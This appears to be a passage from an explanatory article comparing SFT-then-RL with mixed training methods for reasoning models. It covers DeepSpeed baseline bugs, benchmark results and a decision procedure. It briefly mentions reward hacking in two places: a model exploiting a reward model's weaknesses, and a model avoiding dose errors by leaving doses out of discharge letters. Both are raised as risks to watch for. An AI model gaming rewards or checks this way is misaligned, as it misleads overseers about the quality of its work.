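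- LUFFY adds a stronger model's traces to the groups of answers that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two methods and uses SFT on problems that the model failed to solve.
- SRFT adds an SFT loss and an RL loss together in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem when every attempt fails, and GRPO otherwise.

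*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* adds hints. The model first tries each problem unaided. If every attempt fails, it sees part of a reference solution in the next epoch, and a larger part if it keeps failing. When a hint leads to a better answer, the model trains on that answer with SFT, without the hint in the prompt. The model therefore imitates its own wording and learns to answer without the hint.

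If an unaided attempt succeeds with probability p and a hinted one with probability s, the chance of at least one success in K unaided and H hinted attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ × (1 − s)ᴴ

With p = 0.1%, s = 5% and four attempts of each kind, P is about 19%, compared with 0.8% for eight unaided attempts. The paper also includes a proof about training time in a simplified model with two possible responses. As the initial success rate p₀ approaches zero, training time grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀ without hints, but only in proportion to log(1/p₀) with good hints.

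Mixed methods seemed to work well. *SRFT* (Fu et al., 2026) reported scores 9.0% higher on five mathematics tests than RL without SFT. But a developer deciding whether to adopt one would want to compare it with ordinary SFT followed by RL, and many of the published comparisons used a faulty version of SFT.

### Two bugs in the baselines

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. Both affect how the software handles a batch, the set of examples used for one update of the model. A batch is often too large for a graphics processor's (GPU's) memory, so the software processes it in portions and adds up the gradients.

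The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a program that several other training tools rely on. To save GPU memory, developers can have it store part of the update calculation in the computer's main memory. In that setting, when a batch was split into portions, DeepSpeed copied over only the first portion's gradient. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight equal portions, 56 of the examples had no effect on the update. The mistake was easy to miss because training still ran and the model still improved. It had been in the software since September 2024.

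The other bug gave tokens the wrong weights. The SFT loss should be an average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but the software averaged each portion separately and then averaged the results. Suppose one portion has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 900 with an average loss of 0.5. The correct average is 0.55, but the software would compute 0.75, counting each token in the shorter portion nine times as much as a token in the longer one. This way of averaging came from pretraining code, where every portion has the same number of tokens and the two averages agree.

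Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the bugs. Its average on six tests was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 after they fixed only the averaging, 53.4 after only the gradients, and 54.0 after both. A separate program without either bug gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

The developers of the mixed methods had run them in this other program, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the main bug weakened only the SFT models these methods were compared with. In SRFT's comparison, the SFT model was instead weakened by a learning rate one tenth as high as in the other studies and by other unfavourable settings. Better settings raised the SFT score from 48.3 to 53.8 and reduced SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

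The next table compares three mixed methods with corrected SFT, both alone and followed by 500 steps of GRPO. All the methods used about 46,000 mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen figures for the mixed methods are the ones their developers reported.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
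| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by RL scored 57.0 on the Qwen model, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best mixed method. A shorter version with 50 steps of RL and a higher learning rate still scored 55.6, using about half as much computation as LUFFY. SRFT still led in other subjects.

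On Llama, SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 22 points, a much larger gap. Limozin and colleagues attribute this to Llama's pretraining, which included little mathematical reasoning. After SFT, the model began RL with about 60% of its answers earning a reward. Models trained with LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never got above 30% in 500 steps, because they had to learn the mathematics while most of their attempts earned no reward.

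The result does not rule out mixed methods, because Limozin and colleagues did not test whether one would help after a proper SFT stage. They studied only mathematics and models of up to eight billion parameters. Because they did not test RL alone, we cannot tell whether the Qwen model needed SFT. They warn that the same bugs may have affected research on other topics, so some other experiments in which SFT looked weak could have used the same faulty software.

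### Current practice

In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as a common way to train reasoning models, although developers differ in how much they rely on each method. Some researchers want SFT to provide most of the training and RL to refine the model lightly. However, several studies of models that handle images found that SFT before RL made the final model worse, and one found that SFT helped weak base models and harmed strong ones.

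Companies' published advice also differs. Kang and colleagues contrast DeepSeek's case for an initial SFT stage with the warning in Meta's Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain RL. The two positions are compatible if SFT helps in small amounts and harms in large ones, but a developer can't tell from either how much is too much for a new model.

Some recipes add a step between SFT and RL in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Others replace part of the RL with on-policy distillation, as Qwen3's developers did when a stronger teacher was available.

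### A decision procedure

The evidence suggests asking four questions in order:

1. How often does the model already succeed? A developer can sample 64 answers to each of a few hundred training problems. If many problems have both right and wrong answers, RL can start at once. If almost every attempt fails, the developer should read some of the failures. Wrong formatting calls for a few examples, and wrong reasoning for full solutions.
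2. Can a program check the answers? Without a checker, RL has to rely on a reward model, and the trained model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. DeepSeek used human-annotated SFT data for such tasks and limited RL to a few hundred steps.
3. Is there a stronger teacher? If so, SFT on its traces is a cheap way to introduce new steps, and on-policy distillation can refine them. If not, the developer can fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, start with easier problems or give hints.
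4. What must the model not forget? Training on the model's own answers protects existing abilities best. Where SFT has to use other people's answers, *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) recommends a smaller learning rate, which greatly reduced the damage at similar performance on the new task. The weak SFT baseline for SRFT is a warning against going too low.

Suppose a research group wants to train Llama-3.1-8B only for competition mathematics. The group samples 64 answers to each of 200 problems, and 13 of the 12,800 answers are correct, or about 0.1%. The wrong answers have errors in reasoning as well as formatting. RL would waste nearly all its attempts, but a program can check the answers and DeepSeek-R1 is available as a teacher.

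The group should therefore start with SFT on R1's correct long traces and save a version of the model after each epoch. Suppose the version after two epochs solves 20% of held-out problems on a single try and 62% within 64 tries, while the version after eight epochs solves 24% and 55%. The earlier version is the better choice for RL because it can learn from more problems. GRPO can then make the successful solutions more frequent. It may also shorten them, as it did in Limozin's experiments, where the Qwen model's answers shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

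By contrast, a hospital may want a capable chat model to write discharge letters. The model already writes usable drafts, but they don't follow the hospital's layout and sometimes leave out what the family doctor needs to know. No program can judge a whole letter, and privacy rules prevent the hospital from sending records to a stronger model. The model also has to keep following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

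Here most of the training should be SFT, with a few hundred examples and a low learning rate. Staff can correct the model's own drafts instead of writing letters from scratch, so that most of the text stays close to what the model would write anyway. The hospital can add the model's own answers to general requests to the training data, and test safety and instruction following before and after training. A program can still check some details, such as whether every dose in a letter matches the patient's record. If the model keeps getting these details wrong after SFT, a short run of RL could target them, with staff reading samples to check that the model hasn't learned to avoid errors by leaving doses out.
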